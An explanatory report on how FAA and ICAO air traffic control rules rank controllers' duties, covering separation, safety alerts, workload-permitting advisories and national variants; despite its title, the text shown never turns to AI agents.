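# Duty priority and "workload permitting" services in air traffic control, and what they suggest for overseeing AI agents

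## What is an air traffic controller responsible for?

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft by radio from the ground to keep them from colliding. In the United States, they work from a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rulebook, *JO 7110.65BB* (2025). Under its rules, the primary purpose of the air traffic control system is to prevent collisions. Controllers must also keep traffic moving quickly and in an orderly way, and support national security. When the work situation allows, they are also required to give pilots "additional services", such as pointing out nearby aircraft.

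### Sectors, towers and a shared frequency

Responsibility for a flight passes from one controller to another as it travels. Controllers in the airport tower handle aircraft on the ground and in the air close by. In a larger tower, a ground controller directs taxiing and a local controller clears aircraft to take off and land. About five miles out, the tower hands the flight to a TRACON (terminal radar approach control), a radar room that handles arrivals and departures. The TRACON then hands it to an air route traffic control center, which handles the cruise. According to rough figures from the FAA's *The Air Up There Podcast*, a TRACON's airspace extends 20 to 40 miles from the airport and up to between 15,000 and 23,000 feet.

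Radar facilities divide their airspace into sectors. The FAA defines a sector in a center as the area one team is responsible for. The team's radar controller watches the display, talks to the pilots and keeps their aircraft apart, sometimes with an associate's help. When an aircraft nears the edge of the sector, the next controller accepts the handoff and takes over responsibility for separating it, and the crew changes frequency. A crew flying from San Francisco to Washington may talk to more than twenty controllers, according to NASA's *How Air Traffic Control Works*. When traffic is light, a facility can combine positions, so that one person does two jobs and may have several frequencies to monitor.

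Everyone in a sector normally shares one frequency, and two people who transmit at once tend to block each other. While a controller talks to one crew, no other crew can get through, so the FAA moves some talk off that frequency. Busy airports broadcast a recording of routine weather and runway information on a separate channel. The FAA's *Chapter 4. Air Traffic Control*, part of its manual for pilots, lists relieving frequency congestion as one of the reasons. A pilot who wants to know why a controller handled the flight in a certain way has to write or telephone afterwards because, according to the FAA's *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, controllers can't take time from their control duties or overload the radio to explain.

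### Instrument flights and visual flights

A controller's responsibility for an aircraft depends largely on the rules it is flying under. Under instrument flight rules (IFR), the pilot files a flight plan, gets a clearance from air traffic control and can then fly through cloud with no view outside. Nearly all airline flights work this way. Under visual flight rules (VFR), the pilot stays in weather clear enough to see other aircraft and avoids them by sight. A private pilot can cross much of American airspace this way without speaking to a controller.

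Separation means keeping aircraft at least a set distance or height apart. For two aircraft on radar at the same altitude, the FAA minimum is 3 miles within 40 miles of the radar antenna and 5 miles beyond that. Flying's *Separation Standards* gives the usual vertical minimum as 1,000 feet. Only one of the two is required, so aircraft 1,000 feet apart in height may cross directly over each other. Two jets flying head-on at 250 knots each (the general speed limit below 10,000 feet) close a three-mile gap in about 22 seconds.

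Controllers' standard service is to separate IFR flights from other IFR flights. In the FAA's Class B airspace, around the busiest airports, they also separate VFR aircraft, and in Class C airspace, around medium-sized airports, they separate IFR aircraft from VFR aircraft. Elsewhere, a VFR pilot in contact with a radar facility can get traffic information and some navigational help, mostly on a "workload permitting" basis, meaning that controllers must provide it only if they have the capacity. An airliner descending toward a smaller airport may therefore meet a light aircraft that no controller is required to keep three miles away from it.

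Controllers can also give a pilot the job of staying clear of another aircraft. In visual separation, either a tower controller watches both aircraft and keeps them apart, or a pilot who has the other aircraft in sight agrees to avoid it, which the FAA calls pilot-applied visual separation. The FAA's *Section 5. Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* requires a pilot who accepts to manoeuvre as necessary to avoid the other aircraft and to tell the controller promptly on losing sight of it. This saves the controller a lot of work and lets aircraft fly closer together than the radar minima allow, but it depends on the pilot watching the right aircraft.

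### One aircraft through a busy sector

When a regional jet on an instrument flight plan enters a busy approach sector, its handoff has already required some attention from two controllers. The FAA lets the first controller transfer control only after resolving any conflict with other aircraft that controller is separating. The crew then calls on the new frequency. If they don't, the receiving controller has to look for the aircraft, normally within five minutes of its entering the sector.

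Controllers also give crews weather information. Each new recording of the airport's broadcast is identified by a new letter of the alphabet. A crew that gives the current letter doesn't need the controller to read out the wind and altimeter setting, but if the letter is out of date, the controller has to supply what changed. Controllers ask crews about the conditions they are flying through and pass the answers on to the crews behind them.

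A second airliner is now converging from the south at the same altitude, so the controller tells the jet to descend. This is a separation instruction, the core of the job. The crew reads the new altitude back, and the controller has to listen, because catching a mistake in the readback is also the controller's duty. One instruction therefore takes at least two transmissions and the controller's attention until the readback is over.

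The captain asks to skip a bend in the arrival route and fly direct to a later point. Under the FAA's order, the controller can approve this, approve it with restrictions, reply "unable" with a reason if time permits, or reply "stand by". Approval can take the most work, because if the shorter route touches a neighbouring controller's airspace, the two controllers have to agree on it before the pilot gets an answer. "Stand by" takes a second to say, but the controller then has to remember the unanswered request.

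Meanwhile a light aircraft flying under visual rules has appeared ahead of the jet and somewhat below it. The controller points it out to the jet's crew. If the light aircraft climbs into the jet's path, the controller has to issue an urgent warning. Once the jet lines up with the runway, the controller hands it off to the tower. All of this might take ten or twelve minutes, and the jet is one of perhaps a dozen aircraft on the frequency.

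### Advisories and alerts

The two messages about the light aircraft sound alike but serve different purposes. A traffic advisory tells a pilot where a nearby aircraft is, usually well before the situation is urgent. Outside the high-altitude airspace where everyone flies on instruments, the FAA requires controllers to issue one when they judge that two aircraft may come closer than the separation minimum or, where no minimum applies, that the aircraft are close enough to warrant it. One example in the order is "Traffic, ten o'clock, one two miles, southeast bound, one thousand feet below you." The pilot looks to the left and either sees the aircraft or reports that it is not in sight. The controller gives no instruction, though the pilot can ask for a heading that avoids the traffic.

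Controllers issue a safety alert when they believe an aircraft is already unsafely close to another aircraft, terrain or an obstacle. In the order's example, the controller says "Traffic Alert, Cessna Three Four Juliett", reports traffic dead ahead at one mile, and advises the pilot to turn left "immediately". Controllers may say "immediately" only when a pilot must act at once to avoid an imminent situation. For terrain, the controller says "low altitude alert" and tells the pilot to check altitude immediately. Even an urgent alert is advice, and the pilot decides what to do.

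An advisory differs from an alert mainly in how much time it gives the pilot. Two aircraft closing at 500 knots cover twelve miles in almost a minute and a half, and one mile in seven seconds. An early advisory can make an alert unnecessary, because a pilot who has found the other aircraft can stay away from it. Leaving out an advisory usually has no visible effect, since most aircraft that pass near each other don't collide anyway.

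Both messages depend on the controller noticing something. The FAA therefore tells pilots that it cannot mandate safety alerts, but that they can expect them "on a reasonable, though intermittent basis". It also requires a controller who sees an unsafe situation to tell the colleague responsible for the aircraft, rather than assume that colleague has seen it too.

### What protects an aircraft when the controller is silent

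The oldest protection is the pilot's own lookout. Whenever the weather allows, every pilot, including one on an instrument flight plan under radar control, has to see and avoid other aircraft. The FAA tells pilots that their responsibilities and controllers' intentionally overlap in many areas, so that if one party fails, the other can compensate "in many cases". Lookout cannot always compensate for a controller's failure. It does not work in cloud and works poorly at night against city lights, and a small aircraft on a collision course is hard to spot because it hardly moves across the windscreen.

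Many aircraft also carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which picks up signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that answer radar. TCAS I only warns that something is close. TCAS II can also command a climb or a descent, which pilots call a resolution advisory, according to Angle of Attack's *AIM DECODED*, a flight school's commentary on the FAA's manual. Such a command takes priority over the controller's instructions. According to Flight Safety Australia's *ATC notes*, Australian pilots must follow the manoeuvre whatever air traffic control has told them. American controllers may not contradict a manoeuvre that a crew has reported. Once it begins, they stop being responsible for separating that aircraft until, for example, it is back at its assigned altitude, but they can still give it advisories and alerts. TCAS can't detect an aircraft with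 no working transponder, and many light aircraft don't carry TCAS.

The conflict alert is ground software that compares the paths of tracked aircraft. When two are converging dangerously, it sounds an alarm and flashes their labels on the controller's display. A similar function warns of aircraft too low over terrain. Both help a controller who has missed something, but neither alerts the pilot directly. If the controller is talking to someone else, or ignores the alarm after too many false ones that day, the warning does not reach the pilot.

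### The rules and whom they bind

FAA Order JO 7110.65 prescribes procedures and exact phrases for people who provide air traffic control in the United States. Controllers must know the parts that concern their own work and use their best judgment in situations the order doesn't cover, according to the FAA's *Section 1. Introduction*. The FAA revises the order on a fixed schedule. The current version is BB with Change 3, effective 9 July 2026, and the next edition, 7110.65CC, is due on 24 December 2026 (FAA, 2026). Judging by the list of replaced pages in the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), Change 3 did not alter the pages on duty priority and safety alerts. The manual for pilots describes the same arrangements from the pilot's side, and the FAA does not intend it to extend or reduce anyone's responsibilities.

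Internationally, the starting point is Annex 11 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. ICAO's Council adopted the Annex in 1950. It binds states, and individual controllers only through their own country's rules. ICAO's *Air Traffic Services* (2018) explains that member states must conform to a "Standard" (marked by "shall") or notify ICAO that they differ, and that they will endeavour to follow a "Recommended Practice" (marked by "should"). Annex 11 separates air traffic control from flight information service, which provides advice and information useful to a flight, and from alerting service, which summons help for aircraft in trouble. Doc 4444 supplies more detailed operating procedures, which have less legal weight than a Standard. Over the ocean, American controllers may depart from the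 FAA order to conform with ICAO's documents.

### Why the duties need a ranking

One controller handled nearly everything in the jet's passage through the sector over one radio channel, and had little control over when the work arrived. Pilots call when they want something, neighbouring sectors offer handoffs when their aircraft reach the boundary, and a thunderstorm can lead six crews to ask for a new heading within a minute or two.

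On a busy afternoon, a controller can have to turn two converging airliners, point out a light aircraft, give a new arrival the updated weather, get back to a captain who was told to "stand by", and answer a call from the next sector, all at the same time. Each of these is a duty, and whichever the controller takes up first, the others wait. Delaying the weather by thirty seconds would do little harm, but delaying the turn that long could put the two airliners closer together than the separation minimum. The FAA's *Section 5. Surveillance Systems* cautions pilots that traffic volume and workload can prevent a controller from passing on traffic information. Without a ranking of duties, a controller would still leave things undone, and which things might depend on who called most recently or most insistently. The FAA ranks the duties in paragraph 2-1-2 of the order, "Duty Priority", which puts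 separation and safety alerts first.

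## What do the FAA's rules put first, and what may wait?

Most of the answer is in two paragraphs of the FAA's *General Control*, the part of the order with rules common to towers, radar rooms and centers. Paragraph 2-1-1, "ATC Service", lists the purposes of the air traffic control system, and paragraph 2-1-2, "Duty Priority", ranks the controller's work.

### What the system is for

Paragraph 2-1-1 gives the prevention of collisions as the only "primary purpose" and lists traffic flow and national security as additional purposes. The FAA's 2014 edition gave all three as the primary purpose. Under the current text, a controller who holds a departure on the ground to keep it clear of an arrival puts the primary purpose ahead of a lesser one, traffic flow.

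Additional services follow. The FAA describes them as "not optional" for the controller and "required when the work situation permits", and it names six factors that may preclude them:

- the volume of traffic
- congestion on the radio frequency
- the quality of surveillance, meaning how well radar and similar systems show the aircraft
- the controller's workload
- higher priority duties
- the physical inability to scan for and detect the situations that call for a service

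Heavy traffic, a crowded frequency and a high workload usually arrive together, so a controller who leaves out an advisory on a busy afternoon can often point to three of the six reasons. Poor surveillance can occur even on a quiet night. The inability to detect is the only reason that covers a service the controller never knew was due. The FAA sets no numerical thresholds for any of the six, such as a count of aircraft above which the duty lapses, and it does not present the list as complete.

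Traffic advisories are "not optional," so a controller with two aircraft on the frequency and a good radar picture can't skip one just because pilots are supposed to look out for themselves or because the shift is nearly over.

Paragraph 2-1-1 also lets controllers depart from any of the order's procedures and minima, which they otherwise have to follow, when necessary to help an aircraft that has declared an emergency. The minima include separation distances, so even the three miles between two aircraft on radar can be reduced.

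### The one fixed rank

Clause (a) of paragraph 2-1-2 gives "first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts", as the order requires them. The FAA doesn't rank either duty above the other, and they seldom compete, since a controller who keeps aircraft apart has few alerts to issue. Controllers must separate aircraft only where the order requires it, but the duty to issue safety alerts covers any aircraft. For example, two light aircraft flying by sight near a small airport generally have no minimum distance for a controller to protect, so safety alerts are the controller's only first-priority duty to them.

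Clause (a) then leaves "all other provisions of this order" to the controller's good judgment in each situation. Those provisions cover most of the work, from taxi instructions to route changes.

In a note to the paragraph, the FAA explains that it went no further because there are so many variables that it is "virtually impossible to develop a standard list of duty priorities" for every conceivable situation. Controllers have to weigh each set of circumstances and, when more than one action is needed, first take the one "most critical from a safety standpoint". The note was in the 2014 edition, and the FAA kept it unchanged when it rewrote part of the paragraph three years later. A separate order covers flight service staff, who brief pilots and relay clearances but don't separate aircraft. Its *General Control* chapter includes the same reasoning in the body of the rule, without the word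 "virtually".

The note gives controllers a tie-breaker. Suppose one pilot asks for a shorter route just as another reports a flock of geese near the runway. Neither call involves separation or a safety alert, and 2-1-2 doesn't rank either by name. Under the tie-breaker, the controller deals with the geese first. The controller has to compare likely consequences within a second or two, which is easy with geese and a shortcut but harder with a thunderstorm ahead of one aircraft and unreported traffic near another. The tie-breaker also has less formal weight than clause (a), because the FAA uses notes for facts and explanations, according to *JO 7110.65Z*, the 2021 edition of the order.

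After clause (a), the FAA's paragraph lists support for national security, such as reporting suspicious aircraft, in clause (b), weather information in clause (c), and additional services in clause (d). The safest reading is that the duties in clause (a) come first and additional services normally come last, while national security and weather have no settled order between them. Additional services are due "to the extent possible, contingent only upon higher priority duties" and factors such as traffic volume and workload, so they rank below at least some other duties. The lettering suggests that national security also ranks above weather, but clause (a) leaves the order of everything else to judgment, and the paragraph doesn't require a controller to report a suspicious aircraft before warning of a thunderstorm.

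### A danger the controller hasn't noticed

Under paragraph 2-1-6, a controller must issue a safety alert to an aircraft only when "aware" of the danger. The duty therefore has two steps, noticing and warning. The FAA's notes to the paragraph, reproduced in *Safety Alert*, make the alert a first priority "once the controller observes and recognizes" the situation. According to the FAA, workload, traffic volume, the limits of the radar system and the time available affect whether a controller could reasonably have recognised it.

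So workload affects the highest duty as well as the lowest, because a busy controller may not notice that an alert is needed. A controller who sees two aircraft about to meet and finishes reading out a weather report first has broken the rule, however busy the sector. A controller who was too busy to see them may not have broken it, though the pilots hear no warning in either case.

The FAA does expect controllers to remain vigilant, and the notes list conflict alerts, low-altitude warnings, altitude readouts on the display, and pilot reports as ways they may learn of a danger. If the display had been flashing for half a minute, it would be hard to argue that the controller could not reasonably have noticed.

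Both first-priority duties depend on the controller scanning the whole display, but 2-1-2 has no clause for scanning. Its ranking applies only to tasks the controller already knows about. Every lower duty takes some of the attention that scanning needs, so a controller who never puts a weather report ahead of a known conflict can still miss another conflict by handling too many weather reports.

Controllers may leave out parts of even a safety alert. The FAA asks them to suggest a turn, climb or descent to an aircraft in conflict "if feasible", so a warning alone satisfies the rule when there is no time to work out an escape. Once the pilot reports taking action, the controller may stop issuing alerts. Throughout the order, controllers may also omit explanations when time is short. A controller who says "immediately", "expedite" or "unable" adds the reason if time permits.

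Workload also affects how a controller separates aircraft, but the controller must separate them whatever the workload. Paragraph 2-1-3 makes radar separation the preferred method when it brings an advantage and workload, communications and equipment allow it. When workload permits, the FAA also prefers closed-loop clearances, in which the controller turns an aircraft and at the same time names the point where it will rejoin its route. An open-ended heading is quicker to issue, but the controller has to remember to turn the aircraft back.

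### "Not optional", at the controller's discretion

The definition of additional services is in the Pilot/Controller Glossary, the FAA's common dictionary for the two professions. It covers advisory information, and the examples are:

- traffic advisories
- headings that steer a pilot around that traffic, if the pilot asks
- word that the traffic is no longer a factor
- a warning that an aircraft is 300 feet or more from its assigned altitude
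- information about weather and about chaff, the metallic strips that military aircraft release to confuse radar
- help in avoiding weather
- reports of birds
- surveillance of aircraft in holding patterns

ICAO would class much of this as flight information service. The altitude warning is a surprising item on the list, since an aircraft 300 feet off its altitude may be drifting into another aircraft's. If a conflict develops, the controller's duty to separate aircraft takes over, but until then the warning has the same priority as a bird report.

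The FAA's glossary gives the controller complete discretion to decide whether he or she can provide a service, or continue it, in a particular case. The pilot may not question the controller's reason, and the controller does not have to give one. This discretion is in tension with the phrase "not optional".

The two texts can be reconciled, because 2-1-1 is addressed to the controller and the glossary entry mostly concerns what a pilot can expect. The controller must provide the service if there is room for it, but the controller decides at the time whether there is. The pilot can't dispute that decision on the frequency and has no means of enforcing the duty. Whether a supervisor or an investigator can disagree with the decision afterwards is a separate matter.

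The discretion works differently for services that pilots request and services that they don't. If a pilot asks for a heading around reported traffic and the controller can't provide one, 2-1-21 requires the controller to say so. Any request gets some reply, even if it is only "stand by", which the FAA defines as neither approval nor denial. But pilots can't ask about aircraft they don't know are there, and no rule requires controllers to announce that advisories have stopped. A pilot who hears no traffic reports therefore can't tell whether there is no traffic or the controller is too busy to report it.

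### Service by service

Only some paragraphs of the FAA's order include the "workload permitting" condition, and a service's priority doesn't always match how firmly the order words it.

| Service | Wording | Rank in 2-1-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety alert (2-1-6) | Issue if aware of unsafe proximity | First, with separation |
| Weather information (2-1-2, clause c) | Provide or solicit as the order requires | Clause (c), though the glossary also lists it as an additional service |
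| Traffic advisory (2-1-21) | Issue when, in the controller's judgment, aircraft may come closer than the minimum or their proximity warrants it | Clause (d), as an additional service |
| Heading around reported traffic (2-1-21) | Issue on request; if unable, inform the pilot | Clause (d), as an additional service |
| Bird report (2-1-23) | Issue for at least 15 minutes after the sighting, unless the birds are no longer a factor | Clause (d), as an additional service |
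| Traffic information for merging targets (5-1-4) | Issue when targets appear likely to merge | None stated |
| Radar service to visual flights outside Class B and C airspace | Mostly "workload permitting" | None as a package; its traffic advisories fall under clause (d) |
| Notice of a possible pilot deviation (2-1-27) | "notify the pilot, workload permitting" | None stated |
| Direct routing requested by a pilot (2-1-18) | Approve, approve with restrictions, refuse, or "stand by" | None stated |

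Paragraph 2-1-21 doesn't mention workload. It is a plain instruction that covers all instrument and visual flights on the frequency, unless the pilot declines the service. The workload condition comes only from clause (d) of 2-1-2 and the glossary. The bird rule is worded even more firmly and specifies the number of minutes, but the glossary puts it in the same low-priority category.

The rule on merging targets concerns aircraft whose marks on the radar display are about to run together. According to *Merging Target Procedure*, an older US Army training text, it applies to radar-identified aircraft at 10,000 feet and above, and to jets at any height, except in holding patterns. Controllers must tell the crews about each other unless the aircraft are more than the vertical minimum apart. Where that minimum is 1,000 feet, two jets that cross exactly 1,000 feet apart are properly separated,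 but controllers must still tell the crews. *Merging Target Procedures and Safety Alerts*, a training page with older FAA wording, notes that aircraft close so fast that the controller has to speak early enough for the pilot to decide whether to ask for a heading away from the other aircraft.

Neither version of the merging-target rule has a workload condition. But the message is still traffic information, so a controller could argue that clause (d) covers it. A controller could also argue the opposite, that the FAA wrote a separate, stricter rule for fast aircraft because it did not want this message to depend on workload. The order contains no ranking that would settle the question.

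Once a visual flight is on the frequency, the instruction in 2-1-21 covers it just as it covers an airliner. The workload condition matters most when the pilot first calls to ask for radar service, because a flight the controller doesn't take on won't be on the frequency to receive advisories.

The FAA makes the notice of a possible pilot deviation depend on workload more openly than any other service. The notice tells pilots that they may have broken a rule, for example by entering airspace without permission. If a controller leaves it out, this rarely endangers anyone in the air, and the pilot mainly loses the chance to write down what happened while the memory is fresh.

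A direct routing is a change of clearance that would save the airline a few minutes. It isn't advisory information, and it isn't a separation instruction unless the controller needs the turn to keep aircraft apart. It serves the quick flow of traffic in 2-1-1, but 2-1-2 doesn't rank it, so the controller has to judge its priority.

### Weather moves up in 2017

Until 2017, paragraph 2-1-2 had three clauses and didn't mention weather. The glossary listed weather information as an additional service, so a busy controller could put it off, as with bird reports. In April 2017 the FAA inserted weather as clause (c) and moved additional services to (d).

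The FAA's *Briefing Guide* (2017), which accompanied the change, explains why it was made. The agency keeps a "Top 5" list of the hazards that contribute most to risk in American airspace. In 2015, one of them concerned passing on weather information, including the need for controllers to ask pilots about significant conditions and relay the answers. The committee that revises the order proposed the new clause in 2016 to identify weather clearly as a duty priority.

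The new clause does not include the phrase "to the extent possible." It requires controllers to provide and seek weather information according to procedures elsewhere in the order. The FAA rewrote those procedures at the same time. Controllers already had to know the current weather when they came on duty, and now they had to know the forecast too. The FAA also highlighted the requirement to pass weather on early enough for a pilot to make a sound decision about avoiding it.

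The amendment put weather ahead of additional services but gave controllers no more time, so something else had to wait longer, and the FAA didn't say what. The most important item left in clause (d) is the traffic advisory, so as written, a report of moderate turbulence now comes before a warning about a nearby light aircraft. Under the tie-breaker in the note, a controller can reverse that order when the light aircraft is the greater danger. The ranking is also unclear because the glossary still lists weather information as an additional service, which places it both above that category and within it.

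### Advisories for close parallel runways

The FAA's *Traffic Advisories* (2026), a notice in force since 19 May, tightened part of the traffic advisory rule without changing its priority. It covers Class D airspace, which surrounds smaller airports with a control tower, when the airport has two parallel runways 1,000 feet apart or less.

The risk comes from the last turn before landing. Pilots often approach on a "base" leg, at right angles to the runway, and then turn to line up with it. A pilot who turns late overshoots the runway's line and may enter the path of an aircraft landing on the other runway. Controllers must now issue an advisory to both aircraft when one flies straight in and the other turns base for the parallel runway, or when the two will turn toward the runways from opposite sides.

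Outside these cases, the controller still judges whether the aircraft are close enough to warrant a message. The FAA said it removed that judgment here because recent safety events had drawn attention to the risk, and because the order's detailed separation rules for parallel approaches under radar had no equivalent in Class D airspace. Its analysis also indicated that traffic advisories help. The agency could remove the judgment because it could describe the dangerous arrangement exactly, including the distance between the runways and the direction of the turns, which is much harder to do for traffic in open airspace.

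The notice has no workload condition, but it doesn't amend 2-1-2. So the advisories are compulsory whenever one of the three patterns occurs, but they still rank below other duties. A tower controller with an emergency on one runway and a student pilot turning base for the other would still have to use judgment. The notice expires on 24 December 2026, the day the next edition of the order takes effect.

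### Which aircraft comes first

Paragraph 2-1-4, "Operational Priority", ranks aircraft rather than tasks, though it is easy to confuse with the duty priority in 2-1-2. Its basic rule is "first come, first served", as circumstances permit, with a long list of exceptions that includes air ambulances, search and rescue aircraft, the President's aircraft, interceptors on air defence missions, diverted flights, and aircraft that test navigation equipment.

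When the FAA revised the list in 2017, it explained that only aircraft in distress have a fixed rank, with the right of way over all other traffic. The other entries are not in order of importance, so if an air ambulance and a presidential aircraft need the same runway at the same moment, the controller has to choose. The revision also replaced various terms, including "special handling" and "expeditious handling", with "priority handling" for most of the list.

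Giving an aircraft priority doesn't give priority to every task connected with it. Suppose an air ambulance asks for a direct route while two other aircraft are converging. The controller turns the converging pair first, because separation comes before everything else. 2-1-4 applies only after that, and it favours the ambulance over an airliner that asked for a similar shortcut. The FAA acknowledges that heavy traffic may limit priority handling, and it asks controllers to give diverted flights priority only "if able".

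Whether a pilot short of fuel gets priority depends on what the pilot declares. "Minimum fuel" means the aircraft can't accept any undue delay at its destination. The controller must tell the next facility and watch for anything that might delay the flight, but the FAA cautions that the declaration does not imply a need for priority. A pilot who needs priority to land safely should declare an emergency and report the remaining fuel in minutes.

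## How do ICAO and other countries rank the same duties?

Under the FAA's rules, separation and safety alerts come first, and the controller ranks nearly everything else on the spot. In Annex 11, ICAO instead ranks whole services. Suppose the pilot of a small aircraft flying under visual rules asks a radar controller with a full sector for traffic information. An American controller can refuse without giving a reason. In other countries, the service the pilot gets depends largely on the class of airspace and on how the country has turned ICAO's text into its own rules.

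### Five objectives and one rule of precedence

ICAO lists the objectives of air traffic services in section 2.2 of Annex 11:

- a) prevent collisions between aircraft
- b) prevent collisions between aircraft and obstructions on runways and taxiways
- c) speed up the flow of traffic and keep it orderly
- d) give advice and information useful for safe and efficient flight
- e) tell rescue organisations about aircraft that need help, and assist them

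ICAO attaches no priority to the earlier items, even though the list starts with collisions. It uses the letters to sort the objectives into services. Items a) to c) belong to air traffic control service, d) to flight information service and e) to alerting service. If the order were a ranking, a controller would have to finish reading out a weather forecast before reporting a missing aircraft.

Under paragraph 4.1.2, when one unit provides both control and flight information services, control "shall have precedence" over flight information whenever control service requires it. Fiji's aviation authority reproduced this rule and the five objectives in its 2026 standards, which adopt Amendment 55 to the Annex, applicable from 26 November 2026. The sub-paragraph numbers in Fiji's standards may not match ICAO's edition exactly.

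When a sector is full, control service clearly requires precedence, so the small aircraft's request waits. But control service includes objective c) as well as collision prevention, so an instruction that only closes up the spacing between arriving airliners belongs to the higher-ranked service. ICAO lists information about collision hazards for aircraft in airspace Classes C to G under flight information service, which ranks lower. Read literally, 4.1.2 would let a controller close up the arrivals first and mention a converging aircraft afterwards. Control service has precedence only when it requires it, though, and arrivals can usually wait five seconds, so the controller could justify mentioning the converging aircraft first. But the controller has to work that out alone while handling a busy sector.

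ICAO acknowledges part of the problem in a note to 4.1.2. Aircraft on final approach, landing, taking off or climbing may need essential information without delay, even when it has nothing to do with control service. One example would be a report of fresh ice on the runway. But the note is not binding, because notes are not part of a Standard, as ICAO explains in the foreword to the 2001 edition of the Annex.

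### The same request in different airspace

ICAO's airspace classes run from A to G, and visual flights may use all of them except Class A. In Classes B and C, controllers separate visual flights much as American controllers do, and ICAO's Class C adds traffic information about other visual flights. In Class D, visual flights get traffic information about all other flights but no separation. In Class E, all flights receive traffic information "as far as is practical". In Classes F and G, visual flights get flight information service if the pilot asks for it.

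So in Class D the pilot of the small aircraft is asking for a service that ICAO promises unconditionally. A controller with a full sector can keep the aircraft out, because a visual flight needs a clearance to enter, but the class definition makes no exception for workload once the aircraft is inside. The chapter on flight information service is less strict. In another note there, ICAO warns that information about collision hazards will sometimes be incomplete, and that air traffic services "cannot assume responsibility for its issuance at all times". A pilot who reads only the class definitions would expect more service than a controller who follows 4.1.2 and its notes will always provide.

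ICAO provides for pilots to broadcast their positions to each other where collision hazard information needs supplementing or flight information service temporarily breaks down.

### Limits on how many aircraft controllers serve

ICAO's detailed operating procedures are in Doc 4444, *Air Traffic Management* (2016), now with Amendment 12 of November 2024. They deal with overload mainly by limiting traffic in advance. The number of aircraft receiving air traffic control service "shall not exceed" what the unit can safely handle under the prevailing circumstances. A second paragraph sets the same limit for radar and similar surveillance services, based on factors that include the sector's structure, the controller's workload and the equipment's reliability.

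This limits how many aircraft a unit may accept, and neither paragraph has a qualifier. If the sector is at its limit, the unit must refuse radar service to the small aircraft or find more capacity, perhaps by opening another sector. The FAA leaves the same refusal to the controller's discretion. ICAO's limit is weak because ICAO only recommends that authorities assess and declare a capacity for each sector. A country can therefore have a binding limit with no number, and the controller has to judge when the sector has reached it.

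When forecast demand exceeds capacity, authorities must regulate the traffic in advance, for example by delaying departures. A tower, an approach unit or an area control centre may also suspend visual flights around an airport "whenever safety requires such action". The tower then holds visual departures on the ground and recalls local flights, unless it can get special approval for them. ICAO's provisions on telling pilots about such measures differ slightly. Annex 11, which has more legal weight, requires that crews bound for a congested area be told of expected delays or restrictions, while under Doc 4444 they only "should" be told, as soon as practicable.

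An intake limit works well where pilots need permission to enter. It works less well in Class G, where a small aircraft can fly through the area without talking to a controller. If the controller refuses its request for service, the aircraft is still on the display and may soon converge with an airliner that the controller does serve. The controller then has to warn the airliner's crew, which offsets part of the work saved by refusing.

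### "Shall", "should" and "whenever practicable"

ICAO words some duties in Doc 4444 more firmly than others but doesn't rank them. The qualifiers show where it expects controllers to run out of time.

| Duty in Doc 4444 | Wording |
|---|---|
| Keep the number of aircraft within what the unit can safely handle (3.1.1.2, 8.4.2) | "shall" |
| Give every assistance to an aircraft in an emergency (8.8.1.1) | "shall" |
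| Tell a controlled flight about an unknown aircraft on a conflicting path (8.8.2.1) | "shall, whenever practicable" |
| Tell an instrument flight outside controlled airspace that it needs to avoid another aircraft (8.8.2.2) | "should" |
| Warn of bad weather early enough for the pilot to choose a way round (8.6.9.1) | "should" |
| Tell a pilot at once that a surveillance service has stopped (8.6.7.1) | "should" |
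| Offer the most direct route (4.5.7.2.3) | "should whenever possible", subject to workload and traffic |
| Use the radar display to inform flights about conflicting aircraft, as part of flight information service (8.11.1) | "may" |

The third and fourth rows cover nearly the same danger. If an unknown aircraft is closing on an airliner, the controller must tell the crew when practicable, and should suggest a way to avoid it if the crew asks or the situation warrants it. Outside controlled airspace, even telling the crew is only a recommendation, although converging aircraft are no safer there. ICAO doesn't define "practicable", and a controller could plausibly decide that a crowded frequency, a poor radar picture or a more urgent task made a warning impracticable.

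Neither row covers the small aircraft, because both apply only to flights that are under control or on instrument flight plans. A pilot flying visually outside controlled airspace depends on Annex 11, which lists collision hazards as part of flight information service, and Doc 4444 only permits the controller to use radar for this purpose. The controller therefore has a firmer duty to tell the airliner about the small aircraft than to tell the small aircraft about the airliner.

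Under Doc 4444, once a controller has told a pilot that they are receiving a surveillance service, the pilot should also be told immediately if the service stops "for any reason", which would include workload. If the controller keeps the small aircraft on the frequency and passes fewer traffic reports, the service has been reduced but has not clearly stopped, so the recommendation may not apply and the pilot may not be told.

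### The same sentences in national law

Countries give ICAO's sentences different legal force when they adopt them as national rules. Fiji's standards follow Annex 11 almost word for word and put the duties on the national service provider. Sri Lanka does something similar with Doc 4444 in the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka's *Procedures for Air Traffic Services* (2025), which requires the national provider to comply strictly and makes failure to do so an offence. That makes "shall not exceed" a serious matter for whoever staffs the sectors, but it changes much less for a duty that applies "whenever practicable", because the national rule keeps that qualifier.

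In 2018, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed new air traffic services rules that divided up ICAO's text. The accompanying *ICAO PANS ATM Checklist* compares Doc 4444 with the draft and shows whether each provision would become a rule, an accepted way of complying with a rule, guidance, or nothing. Even related terms could be separated. The agency proposed to put "accepting unit", the unit that takes over an aircraft, among the regulation's definitions and "accepting controller" in the guidance. A European controller therefore can't tell from ICAO's verb alone how binding a duty is. The agency kept ICAO's qualifier in at least one definition, that of air traffic advisory service, which aims to separate instrument flights "in so far as practical".

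For the small aircraft, the European rules of the air resemble ICAO's. In Class E the pilot is entitled to traffic information as far as practical, and a controller whose sector is truly full has good reason to give less of it.

### Britain's menu of services

Britain has gone furthest in saying what happens when a controller can't keep up. Much of its lower airspace is Class G, and its rules there are in the Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Flight Information Services* (2021). Pilots ask for one of several services by name:

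- **Basic Service:** general information such as weather and airport conditions. Nobody has to monitor the flight.
- **Traffic Service:** a controller with radar also points out specific aircraft.
- **Deconfliction Service:** the controller also gives headings or levels that aim to keep the aircraft 5 miles or 3,000 feet from uncoordinated traffic.
- **Procedural Service:** a service for instrument flights, which units without radar use for approaches, departures and holding.

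Only instrument flights can get the last two, so the pilot of the small aircraft would ask for a Traffic Service. The controller normally treats another aircraft as relevant if it will pass within 3 miles and 3,000 feet, and aims to report it before it comes within 5 miles. The pilot stays responsible for avoiding collisions, and can fly in Class G without any service.

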